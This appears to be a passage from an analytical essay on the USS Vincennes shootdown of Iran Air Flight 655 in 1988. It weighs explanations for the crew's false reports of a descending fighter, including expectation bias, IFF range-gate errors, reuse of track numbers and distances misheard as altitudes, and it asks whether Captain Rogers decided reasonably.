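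The early altitudes that the crew remembered tended to be too high, though, and the late ones too low, so together they describe a dive. For example, the adviser remembered 9,800 feet when the aircraft was 38 to 40 miles away, but the ship's recorded warning at 40 miles gave 4,000. A belief that the plane had attacked could have distorted memories in both directions after the shooting. Such a belief may or may not have also changed what people saw and said before the shooting, and only errors made before the captain turned the key could have influenced him.

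Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. The Mode II report is close to an example of this, because the identification supervisor trusted his hand-operated device without checking which location it was reading.

In the altitude error, by contrast, Aegis had the correct figure, and the tactical information coordinator would have reported a climb if he had simply read it out. The adviser had his own read-out but, in his words, "reacted to people". The altitude reports are therefore poor evidence that the crew trusted Aegis too much. One could argue that the system's reputation made everyone more confident in the overall picture, including the parts that people had supplied. That would be misplaced confidence in the team and its equipment together, rather than ordinary automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong answer.

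### From one man's error to a shared one

On 6 October 1988, the House Armed Services Committee, chaired by Les Aspin, held a hearing on what psychological research could contribute to military decisions such as the one on the Vincennes. The American Psychological Association helped to arrange it. According to *Volume 7 Issue 19* of the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA) newsletter, witnesses discussed the development of increasingly sophisticated automation, so they were considering the design of the crew's work as well as one petty officer's state of mind.

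Later accounts have also tended to consider everyone in the combat information center. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* contrasts the straightforward story on the data tapes with the account given by the people in the center, and describes "various personnel" reporting a Mode II code from the first contact. Fogarty had applied the term "scenario fulfillment" to one man, so applying it to the five people who, by Roberts's count, described a descent extends his idea considerably.

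The extension is reasonable only if something connected the five operators. If all five had separately read a descent from their displays, expectation alone would be hard to accept as the explanation, and their agreement would suggest a fault in the displays. But they shared voice circuits, and at least one of them could not have seen a descent for himself. He recalled hearing that the target had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but said that his console did not show altitude, so he could only have been repeating what someone else had said. One man's false report could have led several others, who already expected an attack, to sincerely report a descent.

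The theory now has to explain one original error and why others accepted it. Fogarty's remark about the petty officer taking the lead may explain why people listened to the petty officer, but not why the altitude he reported was wrong.

### Objections to the explanation

Fogarty's experts made their diagnosis from a single case, and they had to reconstruct a man's state of mind in the minute before the launch more than two weeks after it. A better-known Navy investigation soon showed the risks of such work. After an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989, the Navy blamed a deliberate suicidal act by a sailor, Clayton Hartwig, relying chiefly on an FBI analysis of his psychology. The House Armed Services Committee had a panel of 14 experts review the evidence, and *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel* (1993) treats the episode as a case study of the problems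 with this kind of psychological reconstruction.

The Vincennes diagnosis was better supported in some respects than the Iowa one. The tactical information coordinator had given his own account, whereas Hartwig was dead. The tapes independently established that the plane had never descended, so there was a definite error to explain. Fogarty's experts were also proposing an honest mistake rather than accusing anyone of a crime. They therefore had less to infer than the investigators of the Iowa explosion, though this doesn't prove that they identified the right mistake.

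The closest available comparison is the frigate Sides. Her crew served in the same waters and heard the Vincennes announce an F-14 over the radio, but this did not make two of her operators or her captain see a dive. One operator remembered watching the aircraft climb to 9,000 or 10,000 feet as the Vincennes prepared to fire, and the other remembered it rising to 10,000 or 11,000. The captain, Carlson, noted 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the P-3.

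But the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not coming toward her. If scenario fulfillment is the right explanation, expectation probably had to combine with danger and overload to produce the error, which fits with Fogarty listing stress and task fixation alongside it. The crew was under stress because the guns were firing, equipment was falling from the consoles and the lights in the large screen displays were flickering. Fatigue is less obvious, since the crew had been at battle stations for only about 40 minutes when the captain turned the key.

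Unnamed officers told The Christian Science Monitor that other Navy crews had prepared to fire at radar contacts and recognized them as civilian just in time. This suggests that mistaken expectations were fairly common in the Gulf and that crews usually corrected them. An explanation of the Vincennes must therefore cover both why its crew expected an attack and why they did not correct the mistake. Controlled experiments could separate the effects of expectation and failed correction, but Fogarty had none to draw on.

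A more troubling complaint is that the theory can explain almost any error. If the petty officer had misreported the speed or the distance, an investigator could just as easily have said that he was fitting the data to an attack. The theory therefore does little to explain the particular error he made.

The best reply is that the theory makes a testable prediction. If the crew were bending data to fit an attack, their mistakes should have made the aircraft look more dangerous, whereas random slips should have made it look safer about as often. The ship's written account gave an altitude that was too low, a speed that was too high, a false descent, a false course toward the ship and a military code that Aegis had never matched to the plane. All five errors made the aircraft look more dangerous. The exception was the wrong Mode III code, which made it look neither more nor less so.

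This is better evidence than the mere fact that the crew made mistakes. But the five errors were not independent, because one person who believed an F-14 was diving could have introduced several of them while compiling the account. The crew also wrote the account after the launch, so it is stronger evidence that their beliefs shaped their memories than that they had misread their displays.

The radar tracker who read the warnings on the military distress frequency called the aircraft an Iranian fighter, and then an F-14, but he still gave its speed and course correctly. In his last warning, at 06:54, both matched the data in Aegis. If a false belief could lead the crew to report a climbing aircraft as descending, one might expect it to have distorted the speed and course too.

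Part of the answer is that someone other than the tactical information coordinator read out the warnings. The men who read them were also following a set form of words, which required them to read numbers from a screen to a stranger. The coordinator was reporting informally to officers who he feared were not paying attention.

Falling distance and rising speed already fitted an attack, so nobody needed to distort them. The climb fitted least well. The last altitude that anyone read out in a recorded warning from the Vincennes was 10,000 feet, at 20 miles. The final warning gave course and speed but no altitude. The most useful comparison would be a recording of one crew member reading the altitude correctly while another reported a descent, but there is none.

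Scenario fulfillment does not easily explain the timing of the error. The tactical information coordinator was calling the aircraft an F-14 by about 06:50, but Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching the captain stayed correct until about 06:53:45. The F-14 label had therefore been in use for more than three minutes before the captain was given a false descent, so something else must have changed near the end. Stress had been building, and the plane was approaching the distance at which an attack would make sense. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and Crowe placed the first false report between 15 and 12 miles. A crew waiting for an attack might have expected a dive at about that point.

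Neither Fogarty nor Crist made this argument, and it depends on Crowe's timing. If the petty officer's own, later timing is right, the expectation of an attack may have shaped what the crew remembered more than it shaped what the captain heard.

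## The view that the equipment misled the crew

The crew wrongly reported that the airliner had sent an F-14's code and that it was descending, which made it seem to be an attacking fighter. Several people who have studied the shootdown think the equipment can explain both errors, with little reference to the psychology of expectation. Their case is strong for the code but harder to judge for the descent, because nobody recorded what the operators said and there are four competing explanations.

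### How the airliner got a fighter's code

The range gate on the identification supervisor's hand-operated IFF device did not follow the aircraft he had hooked. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, this is probably how he came to read code 1100:

1. At 06:47 he hooked the airliner as it left the runway, 47 miles away, and placed the gate over Bandar Abbas.
2. He kept the airliner hooked for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved toward the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed over the airfield. At the speeds the radar recorded, the plane flew about six or seven miles in that time.
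3. The ship's queries also reached military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and one of them answered in Mode II.
4. That reply came from inside the gate, so the device displayed it.
5. The supervisor had the airliner hooked, and he took the code to be the airliner's.

A plane on the ground 47 miles away would normally be below the ship's radio horizon. But the Joint Electronic Warfare Center in Texas calculated from that morning's weather that the Vincennes was inside two radio ducts. They reached up to about 78 feet and 485 feet, and IFF signals would have traveled well in both. The ship's tapes confirmed that its radar was detecting objects unusually far away.

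Nobody identified the aircraft that replied. Intelligence reports placed at least one F-14, about six F-4s and a C-130 transport at the field that day, and Fogarty thought any of the three types could have sent the code. The C-130 was about to leave, and took off almost as the missiles were launched. It was then sending code 11 in Mode I, another military mode, and Fogarty noted that an operator might confuse this with code 1100 in Mode II. The signal that led to the F-14 identification may therefore have come from the C-130. Crowe called a ducted reply possible and Crist called it plausible, but neither made a stronger claim.

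This error is the best evidence for blaming the design, because it can be explained without distorted perception. The supervisor read a code that his device actually displayed. To avoid the mistake, he had to remember, while doing other work, that the gate and the hooked symbol were no longer in the same place. Fogarty asked for a gate that would follow the hook and for a review of how the Navy trained people to use the device.

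The range gate explains one man's reading, but other men also remembered seeing the code. An air controller said both the Mode II code 1100 and a Mode III code had appeared on his character read-out. The read-outs displayed only codes that Aegis had matched to a track, and Aegis never matched a Mode II code to the airliner. He had probably heard the code and later remembered seeing it. The radar tracker remembered a single Mode II reply on his own hand-operated device when the plane was 20 miles away, about two minutes after the supervisor's announcement. If he was right about the distance, a gate left over the runway during the first 90 seconds does not explain what he saw.

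The displays also made the mistaken identification look more certain than it was. Once an operator had typed "F-14" beside the track, anyone looking at the large screen display could read the label but could not tell that it was based on one unrepeated reply. Crist thought that entering the supervisor's report into the system had turned it into "a positive, authoritative identification".

The crew had a paper timetable of airline flights. Cox writes that the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check it for a scheduled flight, and that the sailor found none. Cox blames the darkness of the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The timetable gave the departure as 09:50 in Iran, which was 06:20 on the ship's clocks, but the plane appeared on radar at 06:47. A screen listing expected flights in the ship's own time would have removed the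 problems of darkness and time difference, though not the late departure.

### Working out a climb from changing numbers

Altitude was harder to follow than position. The large screen display did not show it, and two of the four screens covered only eight miles, a scale suited to the boats. The character read-out listed altitude among eleven kinds of entry and did not indicate when an aircraft was climbing.

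The tapes show how small the changes in altitude were. Between 20 miles and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner rose from about 10,000 feet to 12,950, or just under 300 feet per mile. An operator who glanced at the read-out once a mile, or about every ten seconds, had to remember the last figure through gunfire and other people's voices and notice that, say, 11,700 had become 12,000.

The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had noticed the climb without having a console. The captain had seated him at a worktable behind the large screens to keep a written timeline, and from there he could see the air-warfare adviser's read-out. It is not known whether he recorded altitudes. If he did, he had the earlier figures on paper, while everyone else had to remember them.

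Crowe and Carlucci visited a mock-up of the Aegis room at Wallops Island, Virginia, before the report came out. Crowe wrote that, to their "inexperienced eyes", the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted vital data on the large screen so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to keep looking between displays.

These criticisms explain why a false report of a descent could go uncorrected, but they explain less well why anyone made one. The same read-outs had given the crew correct altitudes for several minutes, and the men who broadcast the warnings read those altitudes out accurately. The consoles switched their source of altitude from the plane's transponder to the ship's radar at 06:50, nearly four minutes before the false reports. Just before impact the radar's figure was about 600 feet higher than the transponder's, so the switch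 would more likely have looked like a sudden climb.

### Four explanations for the descent

The false reports of a descent could have come from expectation, from another aircraft that had been assigned the airliner's old track number, from confusing distance with altitude, or from later memories of the falling wreck. Each of these except expectation would have produced particular numbers, which can be compared with the ones the crew gave.

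| Possible source | Altitude | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in the last seconds before launch | 12,370 to 12,950 feet, climbing | 380 to 385 knots | 06:54:00 to 06:54:22 |
| Aircraft with the old number, 4474 | 11,900 feet when an operator looked | 448 knots | 06:51 to 06:53:45 at the latest |
| Distance mistaken for altitude | 11,000 feet at 11 miles, 10,000 at 10, 9,000 at 9 | No effect | From about 06:54:10 |
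| Falling wreck | 7,800 feet, 33 seconds after impact | Not in the released timeline | After 06:54:43 |
| *The ship's written account, for comparison* | *7,800 feet, descending* | *445 knots* | *Sent at 16:30* |

The theory that the crew's expectations misled them predicts errors that make the aircraft look more like an attacker, but it does not predict any of these figures. Captain Rogers rejected the theory altogether. In his 1992 memoir, *Storm Center*, he quoted the draft report of a Navy medical team that had spent three days with the crew. As Roberts reprints the passage, the team accepted that an expectant frame of mind can lead people to misinterpret data, but found it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would share the same distortion.

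Roberts treats this team as the one that advised Fogarty. But by her own account it left on 7 August, ten days after he signed his report, so it probably made a separate visit. It also had a different purpose, which was to judge whether the crew was psychologically fit to go on fighting. The team's argument assumes that all five men had looked at their displays for long enough to judge, which cannot be true of the man whose console did not show altitude.

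### The discarded track number

Rogers preferred an explanation involving a second aircraft. At 06:48 the Vincennes replaced the airliner's first track number, 4474, with 4131. Three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester joined the data link. It was using 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast.

Cox gives the simplest account of how this could have misled the captain. Rogers asked for an update on 4474, meaning the approaching aircraft, and someone replied that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. The reply was true of an American jet coming down toward its carrier. On this account, the mistake was to use a track number that had been correct a few minutes earlier, and nobody misread a display or distorted anything.

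Dotterway went further in her thesis. She used graphs and regression analysis to compare the recorded altitudes, speeds and distances with those witnesses remembered, and found that the results supported Rogers. According to Roberts's summary, Dotterway believed that Aegis itself had swapped the numbers of the airliner and an A-6 attack plane from the Forrestal. The crew would then have watched the A-6 descend on their monitors while the tapes recorded the airliner climbing. Dotterway concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought.

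Her statistical comparison can show that the remembered altitudes do not follow the airliner's climb, but not that they came from an A-6, because the wreck also produced low and falling altitudes. She and Roberts, her thesis supervisor, were more cautious in *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995), where they presented the transposed numbers as one possible explanation and considered how far they could have contributed.

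Fogarty had ruled out a crossover of tracks. His analysts found that the data link never gave the number 4131 to two aircraft at once during the engagement, which is strong evidence against a transposition inside Aegis. The recorded warnings are also strong evidence against it. The man who read the last one, at 06:54, gave a course and speed that matched the airliner's. If his console had shown the other jet's data, he would have read out nearly 450 knots.

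But the finding does not contradict Cox's account. Fogarty asked whether the computers had confused two aircraft, while Cox's account requires only that someone said an old number aloud.

The tapes contain one piece of evidence in Cox's favor. During the minute that began at 06:52, an operator on the Vincennes hooked track 4474 for five seconds. His read-out gave a distance of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. That speed is within three knots of both the 445 in the ship's written account and the 450 that one of the men broadcasting warnings remembered. In the timeline, the airliner never exceeds 385 knots. A second aircraft explains the wrong speed better than any of the other three explanations.

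The altitude fits less well. The jet could be the source of the 7,800 feet in the ship's account only if it lost 4,100 feet in the 40 seconds before the computers dropped its track, a descent of more than 6,000 feet a minute. A carrier jet can descend that fast, but the timeline gives only one altitude for this one, which is not enough to confirm that it was descending. The operator would also have had to overlook the jet's distance and the fact that it was friendly.

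The timing is a more serious difficulty. The computers dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator's query. Even if he made the query in the last second of 06:52, the number would have left the system by about 06:53:45. He probably made it earlier, since the timeline lists it before the plane's arrival at 22 miles, which would mean the number was gone soon after 06:53. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching the captain were correct until about 06:53:45, and Crowe put the first false report after that. By their timing, 4474 was no longer in the system when the descent was first announced, so anyone who looked it up then would have found no such track.

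Cox's exchange could still have happened a minute or more earlier. He places it when the aircraft was closing at 360 knots, which was the airliner's speed at 06:52, the same minute as the five-second query. The radar tracker and the missile system supervisor also remembered the descent starting around that time. Fogarty's finding about correct altitudes applied to one voice circuit, so it does not rule out a question the captain asked across the room. But the exchange does not appear in Fogarty's timeline. Cox gives two general sources for his whole account, Fogarty's report and a 2012 history by David Crist, and does not say which describes the exchange.

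The old number probably did not confuse the tactical information coordinator either, who did most to spread the report of a descent. He remembered the number changing while the plane was still more than 30 miles away, and at 06:51 he correctly called the plane 4131 on a recorded radio net.

Rogers said that Fogarty's team had been briefed about the track numbers, and Roberts found no evidence that the team had used the information. But she and Dotterway were working from the unclassified report. Censors had removed the entries on the merging of the two numbers and the Manchester's use of 4474, though they left in the five-second query. The fuller version, released later, shows that the investigators had included all three in their timeline. However, none of Fogarty's published opinions addresses the possibility that somebody said the wrong number.

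### Distance mistaken for altitude

Crist wrote that the tactical information coordinator had reported the aircraft losing altitude at 1,000 feet per mile. That figure is suspiciously neat, because listeners would infer exactly that rate if he called out the range in miles ("eleven, ten, nine") and they mistook the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet.

The petty officer's testimony fits this pattern. He remembered the aircraft staying at 11,000 feet from 15 miles away until 11 miles, then being at 10,000 feet and descending at 10 miles. At both 11 and 10 miles, the altitude he remembered in thousands of feet matched the distance in miles. The aircraft was actually at about 12,950 feet when it was 10 miles away.

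Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have called out only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes, or might have misread his display and swapped the two figures. If he called out only distances, the mistaken belief that the plane was descending began with his listeners, and his own memory of a falling altitude would have to be a later mistake.

The way the crew talked made either error easier. Fogarty found that operators knew the standard procedures for speaking on the internal circuits but did not always follow them. The radar tracker testified that he had announced on another circuit that the contact was decreasing, without giving its track number. He meant its altitude, but the aircraft's distance really was decreasing, and a listener who heard only "decreasing" could not have known which he meant.

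This explanation works only when the aircraft was close. At 14 miles, the same mistake would have produced an altitude of 14,000 feet, higher than the 11,000 the petty officer remembered from a mile earlier. Listeners would at first have heard a climb, and would have noticed a descent only if they forgot the earlier figure and followed the new ones down. The explanation is therefore hard to reconcile with Crowe's view that the false reports began between 15 and 12 miles. It fits much better with the petty officer's own timing, according to which his reports came too late to have much influence on the captain.

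Mistaking distances for altitudes also does not explain everything the other witnesses said. One man recalled hearing that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 feet when it was 12 miles away. Even if he had mistaken every distance from 15 miles to 12 for an altitude in thousands of feet, he would have heard a drop of only 3,000 feet.

### Memories of the falling wreck

After the missiles hit, the crew's displays did show track 4131 descending. The system recorded the wreck at 10,500 feet at 06:55:04, then at 8,300, 6,500, 4,700, 3,000 and 1,900 feet at ten-second intervals. Anyone who kept the airliner hooked would have been reading the right track correctly when he saw its altitude fall by roughly 2,000 feet every ten seconds.

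The distances some witnesses gave are good evidence that they were remembering this fall. Three operators recalled an altitude of 7,000 or 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles, and all three placed it at the moment the missiles struck. But the first missile hit at eight miles, so they must have seen those readings afterward, as the aircraft fell. One of the three said he had written down 7,800 feet and six miles on his console.

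The falling wreck is therefore the most likely source of the 7,800-foot altitude in the ship's written account. It does not obviously explain the 445-knot speed, though the released timeline gives no speeds for the fall.

### Which explanations fit together

Different people may have made different mistakes at different times. The ship's written account could combine a Mode II code from a plane on the ground, a speed from the jet over the Gulf of Oman and an altitude from the airliner's wreck, and no single misreading produces all three figures.

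Expectation and the confusion of distance with altitude are also compatible explanations. Someone who mixes up two numbers will usually notice if the result makes no sense, but the crew of the Vincennes thought an F-14 was attacking, so a falling altitude made sense to them. The error would then have begun with the way operators read and called out numbers, and the crew would have accepted it because they expected an attack.

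Cox's exchange about 4474 could have come before all this. If the captain had already heard at 06:52 that the aircraft was descending, later calls would have seemed to confirm it. Dotterway's transposition is the hardest to combine with the rest and has the weakest evidence. It requires the consoles to have displayed the wrong aircraft while the crew was still reading out the right one's course and speed.

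For the last half-minute before the launch, the confusion of distance with altitude fits the petty officer's numbers best. It remains a reconstruction from his memory, however, and several kinds of evidence that could test it are missing:

- A recording of what the operators said. A camera team was aboard, and Cox describes its footage as showing confusion and cheering, but he mentions no call about altitude.
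- The console records of the captain, the adviser and the tactical action officer, which would show whether one of them looked up 4474.
- The track that the tactical information coordinator had hooked in the final minute. The released timeline does not give it, though the Navy's analysts could have recovered it from his button presses.
- A record of the jet's altitude from the Forrestal or the Manchester, which would settle whether it was descending. Roberts cites press reports that Fogarty's team never interviewed the commanders aboard the Forrestal.

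### Rochlin's criticism of the whole system

Gene Rochlin, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the search for one man's mistake had missed the larger failure. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990), he called the claim that Aegis had worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all" and compared it to saying that an operation was successful but the patient died. He defined the system as the whole ship, including its crew, so he considered shooting down an airliner a system failure however well the radar performed.

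Rochlin based his argument on Martin Landau's distinction between control and management. Control is possible when people have correct information and a tested model of how events will unfold, so that they can compare what is happening with the model and correct any difference. Management means acting without such a model and adjusting along the way, as an outfielder does when drifting back under a fly ball. Rochlin thought battle would always require management, but that the Navy had equipped and trained the Vincennes for control. When the situation did not match the attack they had prepared for, the crew had neither the time nor the training to think of another scenario.

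Rochlin had been part of a research group that watched combat teams on American aircraft carriers. He wrote that the tactical action officer there combined information from many sources into a picture of the battle. On the Vincennes, the missile system was at the center, and the captain's main task was to decide whether to let it fire. The officers also depended on abstract displays from equipment whose inner workings they could not see.

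He largely rejected stress as an explanation. Confusion and danger are normal in battle, and he saw no evidence that the Vincennes had faced more of either than a warship's crew should expect. He considered a ship that cannot work under those conditions a failure as a weapon. This is a good argument against treating stress as an excuse, but it does not show that stress had no effect on what the crew saw and said.

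Rochlin's main evidence was the frigate Sides, which had simpler equipment and whose captain judged the aircraft harmless. The Sides was clear of both the gun battle and the plane's path, yet Rochlin wrote that she and the Vincennes had been in "precisely the same circumstances". Elsewhere in the paper he acknowledged that the Sides was under less pressure. Her crew also got numbers wrong, despite the simpler equipment. One officer remembered the airliner at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots as it left Bandar Abbas, when the Vincennes's tapes showed 2,500 feet and 232 knots. Others gave its Mode III code as 6707 or 6710 instead of 6760.

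The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of Aegis from the effects of danger and position. Rochlin is more convincing on the Navy's definition of success, which covered the sensors and computers but not whether the people using them could understand the situation correctly in time. He does not say how a climb was reported as a descent, and his argument would hold whichever of the four explanations is right.

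## Whether the captain decided reasonably

The crew misread the airliner's altitude and IFF code and reported both to Captain Rogers during a gun battle. He had less than four minutes to decide what to do. Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all concluded that he had decided correctly on the information he had. Crowe also argued that correcting the crew's mistakes would not have changed the tactical picture much.

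### The case for firing

In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe went through the mistakes and then set them aside. He thought the captain would have faced six problems in any case:

- The ship was fighting Iranian boats.
- An aircraft labeled "unidentified assumed hostile" had taken off from a military airfield.
- It was heading straight for the ship and getting closer.
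- It was sending out no signals that would settle what it was.
- It had not answered any warnings.
- There was very little time.

Rogers had every right, in Crowe's view, to suspect that the aircraft was joining the battle "until proved otherwise. The proof never came."

The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute. Rogers wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles, because his missiles were less likely to stop it inside that distance. An Iranian plane carrying Maverick missiles could have fired from as far as 13 miles, so by waiting, Rogers had already let a possible attacker come close enough to shoot first. Fogarty thought the delay showed that Rogers understood how serious the consequences would be, and gave him credit for it.

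Crowe also considered the errors one by one. He argued that the false Mode II code mattered little because a warplane can send a civilian code or none at all, as Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April. Without the F-14 label, in his view, the captain would still have had to treat the aircraft as an assumed enemy. Its place in an airway proved little, since airways covered more than half of the Gulf and an attacker might choose to fly in one. Its altitude did not rule out an attack either, because a plane nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still descend and attack. At the August press conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said of the mistakes, "Even cumulatively, they do not change the picture in a decisive way."

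The journalist David Evans, one of Rogers's strongest critics, quotes Rogers's own account, *Storm Center*, in a 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute. Rogers wrote that at 06:53, just before he authorized the launch, he asked again whether the aircraft's IFF code was that of an Iranian military plane, and his crew reaffirmed that it was. If so, he was still checking at the last minute. But the exchange does not appear in Fogarty's released timeline, and Aegis had only ever matched a Mode III code to the aircraft. Rogers told a television interviewer in 1992 that "when you don't have time, you basically take what you have".

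In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein argued that experienced commanders under this kind of pressure rarely compare options. They recognize a situation as a familiar type, and if it is unclear they build a story that explains the cues and act on it. By that standard, Rogers should be judged on whether an attack explained what he had heard better than an airliner did. An attack was the better explanation because it fit the reported military code, dive and turn toward the American ships, while someone who believed the aircraft was an airliner would have had to dismiss all three. If the reports had been accurate, an airliner that had left late would have been the better explanation, because it would have accounted for almost everything, including the silence and the lack of military radar signals.

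A difficulty for Crowe's argument is that his six facts, though mostly true, would have been just as true of any airliner that took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai that morning. It would have left from the same runway, flown down the same airway toward the fighting and given the captain the same few minutes to decide. The label "assumed hostile" added no evidence, because standing orders applied it to every aircraft coming from Iran.

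One of the six was also out of date by the time Rogers fired. The aircraft stayed at a bearing of 025 degrees from the ship until it was 34 miles away, as an aircraft on a collision course would. The bearing then changed to 018 degrees at 16 miles and 010 degrees at 10 miles. On a course of 211 degrees, the plane would have passed between three and four miles from the ship if the ship had not moved. That would not have ruled out a missile attack, but it counted against a suicide attack.

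The rules of engagement supported both sides. A captain had to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. Crowe's phrase "until proved otherwise" comes close to reversing that requirement. But a supplementary order allowed captains to act in self-defense if a potentially hostile aircraft kept closing after a warning and they judged an attack imminent. The order included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Fogarty found that Rogers had stayed within the rules "based upon the information presented to" him, which leaves open whether accurate information would have justified the same decision.

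The same order told captains to go beyond radio warnings and suggested locking on with fire-control radar, shooting flares, flashing searchlights and firing warning shots. Rogers ordered a radar lock at 20 miles, but his crew had not completed the authorization, so Aegis assigned no guidance radar to the aircraft until after he had turned the firing key. The crew of the Sides remembered locking on earlier, but an airliner would not normally have detected the lock. Fogarty's timeline records no flares or warning shots meant to get the pilot's attention, though the pilot might not have seen them in time because visibility was eight to ten miles.

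### Whether the false altitude mattered

The three senior officers agreed that Rogers should not be punished, but they disagreed about how the false report of a descent had affected his decision. Crowe wrote that nobody could say with assurance. He thought the report might have confirmed a choice Rogers was already making, but was unlikely to have "settled the issue one way or another". Rogers testified that altitude had been only one piece of information among many.

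Crist gave the reported descent much more weight. He noted that as the aircraft came within ten miles, the crew had told Rogers it was ignoring warnings, was not behaving like an airliner, had a military IFF code and, "most importantly", was losing altitude, speeding up and closing on the ship. He thought the air-warfare adviser's last report, of a rapid descent directly toward the ship, "may have been pivotal".

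Fogarty's view was closer to Crist's. He wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Elsewhere he called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. But he meant mainly height, since he expected crews to dismiss an aircraft as a threat only above about 25,000 feet. Flight 655 would have been too low to dismiss even if everyone had reported its altitude correctly.

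Fogarty's list of the captain's sixteen main reasons for firing helps to test Crowe's claim. The tapes contradict something in four of them: the Mode II code, the loss of altitude, the turn toward the Montgomery and the maneuver into an attack position. Most of the others concern the background, such as the attack on the Stark and the holiday warning, or things the captain could not find out, such as what the plane looked like. The true entries about the aircraft itself are that it came from Bandar Abbas, flew fairly low and slightly off the center of its airway, approached at increasing speed, gave off no detectable radar signals and did not answer. All of these fit an airliner that had just taken off, so the false reports were the only evidence about the aircraft that clearly pointed to an attack.

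Admiral Less's approval also depended on the errors. The report lists three things he considered: the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, the ship had said it was inbound, and he had told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. But Less, who had no usable tactical picture of his own, might have asked more questions about an unidentified aircraft.

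The Pentagon considered censuring the adviser, which suggests that some senior officials thought the errors had mattered. According to the Los Angeles Times, Carlucci withdrew a proposed letter of censure that faulted the adviser for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain.

Rogers waited at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Since that contrary evidence delayed him, a correct report that the plane was climbing through 12,000 feet might have delayed him again, although he could not have waited much longer. But if the tactical information coordinator remembered the timing correctly, his reports came too late to matter much, and Crowe was right for a different reason.

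### An example in odds

The disagreement between Crowe and Crist partly depends on how likely an Iranian fighter was before anyone reported a descent. One way to calculate this is to start with the odds of a fighter against an airliner, then multiply them, for each new piece of evidence, by how many times more likely that evidence is with a fighter than with an airliner. The starting figures below come from Fogarty's report, but the multipliers are invented for illustration.

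Flight frequencies at Bandar Abbas gave odds of six to one in favor of an airliner. Airlines had listed six departure times for 3 July, and F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. Counting all ten listed departures would make the odds ten to one, but several of those were different destinations under the same flight number and departure time.

The time of day changes the odds much more. Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave before 12:40 local time. F-14s had flown a patrol before then on six of the previous eight days, so the odds for that part of the day were only four to three in favor of an airliner. The patrols on 1 and 2 July were listed as starting at 07:00 Greenwich time, 13 minutes after the airliner's take-off time on the 3rd. F-4s also flew from the airfield.

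A crew might instead have judged the odds from the aircraft that American ships had been challenging by radio. Of 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, which gives odds of more than 60 to one in favor of a military plane over an airliner.

The aircraft's silence on the military distress frequency was almost no help in judging whether it was an airliner or a military plane. The regional command had told arriving ships that neither Iranians nor airliners would answer on that channel. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane had even answered a challenge that morning, so military aircraft did not always stay silent.

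Airliners were supposed to listen on the civilian distress frequency, and some did. On 8 June a British Airways flight near Dubai answered the USS Halyburton, followed the ship's instruction to turn and nearly hit another airliner. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute study, the pilot of Flight 655 was probably too busy to listen, and the Navy later told the UN aviation agency that only one warning was unmistakably meant for him. The Sides sent that warning about 40 seconds before the launch. The Vincennes could not easily have called the controllers either, because American ships had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and changing its settings could take an hour.

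Suppose that 90 percent of fighters and 60 percent of airliners in this position would not have answered. Silence would then multiply the odds that the aircraft was a fighter by 1.5.

A reported descent should count for more, because an airliner seven minutes into a climb has little reason to come down. If a careful crew would report a descent for half of approaching fighters but for only one airliner in 20, the report would multiply the odds that the aircraft was a fighter by ten. If a crew under stress wrongly reported a descent for one airliner in five, the report would multiply those odds by only 2.5. The table shows the chance of a fighter at each stage. The last two columns are alternatives, and both include the aircraft's silence.

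| Starting figures | Before other evidence | After silence | After a descent reported by a careful crew | After a descent reported by a crew under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten listed departures, one F-14 patrol | 9% | 13% | 60% | 27% |
| Six departure times, one F-14 patrol | 14% | 20% | 71% | 38% |
| Before 12:40 only | 43% | 53% | 92% | 74% |
| Aircraft challenged by radio | 98% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

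Someone who starts from the day's departures will find the descent decisive, as Crist did, while someone who starts from the challenges will already have decided and will give the altitude little weight, as Crowe did. In every row, the aircraft's silence alone changes the answer by ten percentage points or less.

The challenge figures are a poor starting point for judging what the aircraft was. Crews rarely challenged aircraft that looked like airliners, so the figures mostly cover planes that had already made someone suspicious. They also include the whole region and every kind of Iranian military plane, including patrol aircraft like the P-3. A captain who started from these figures and then treated the closing course as further evidence would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

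The morning figures are better, since they concern the right airfield at roughly the right time. They still leave out the battle, which made an Iranian fighter more likely, as it had on 18 April, and Flight 655's delay. Unless the crew had already seen the flight leave, the timetable showed that an airliner was overdue and therefore a good candidate for the next takeoff. Crowe instead treated the takeoff time, 27 minutes after any scheduled departure, as evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner.

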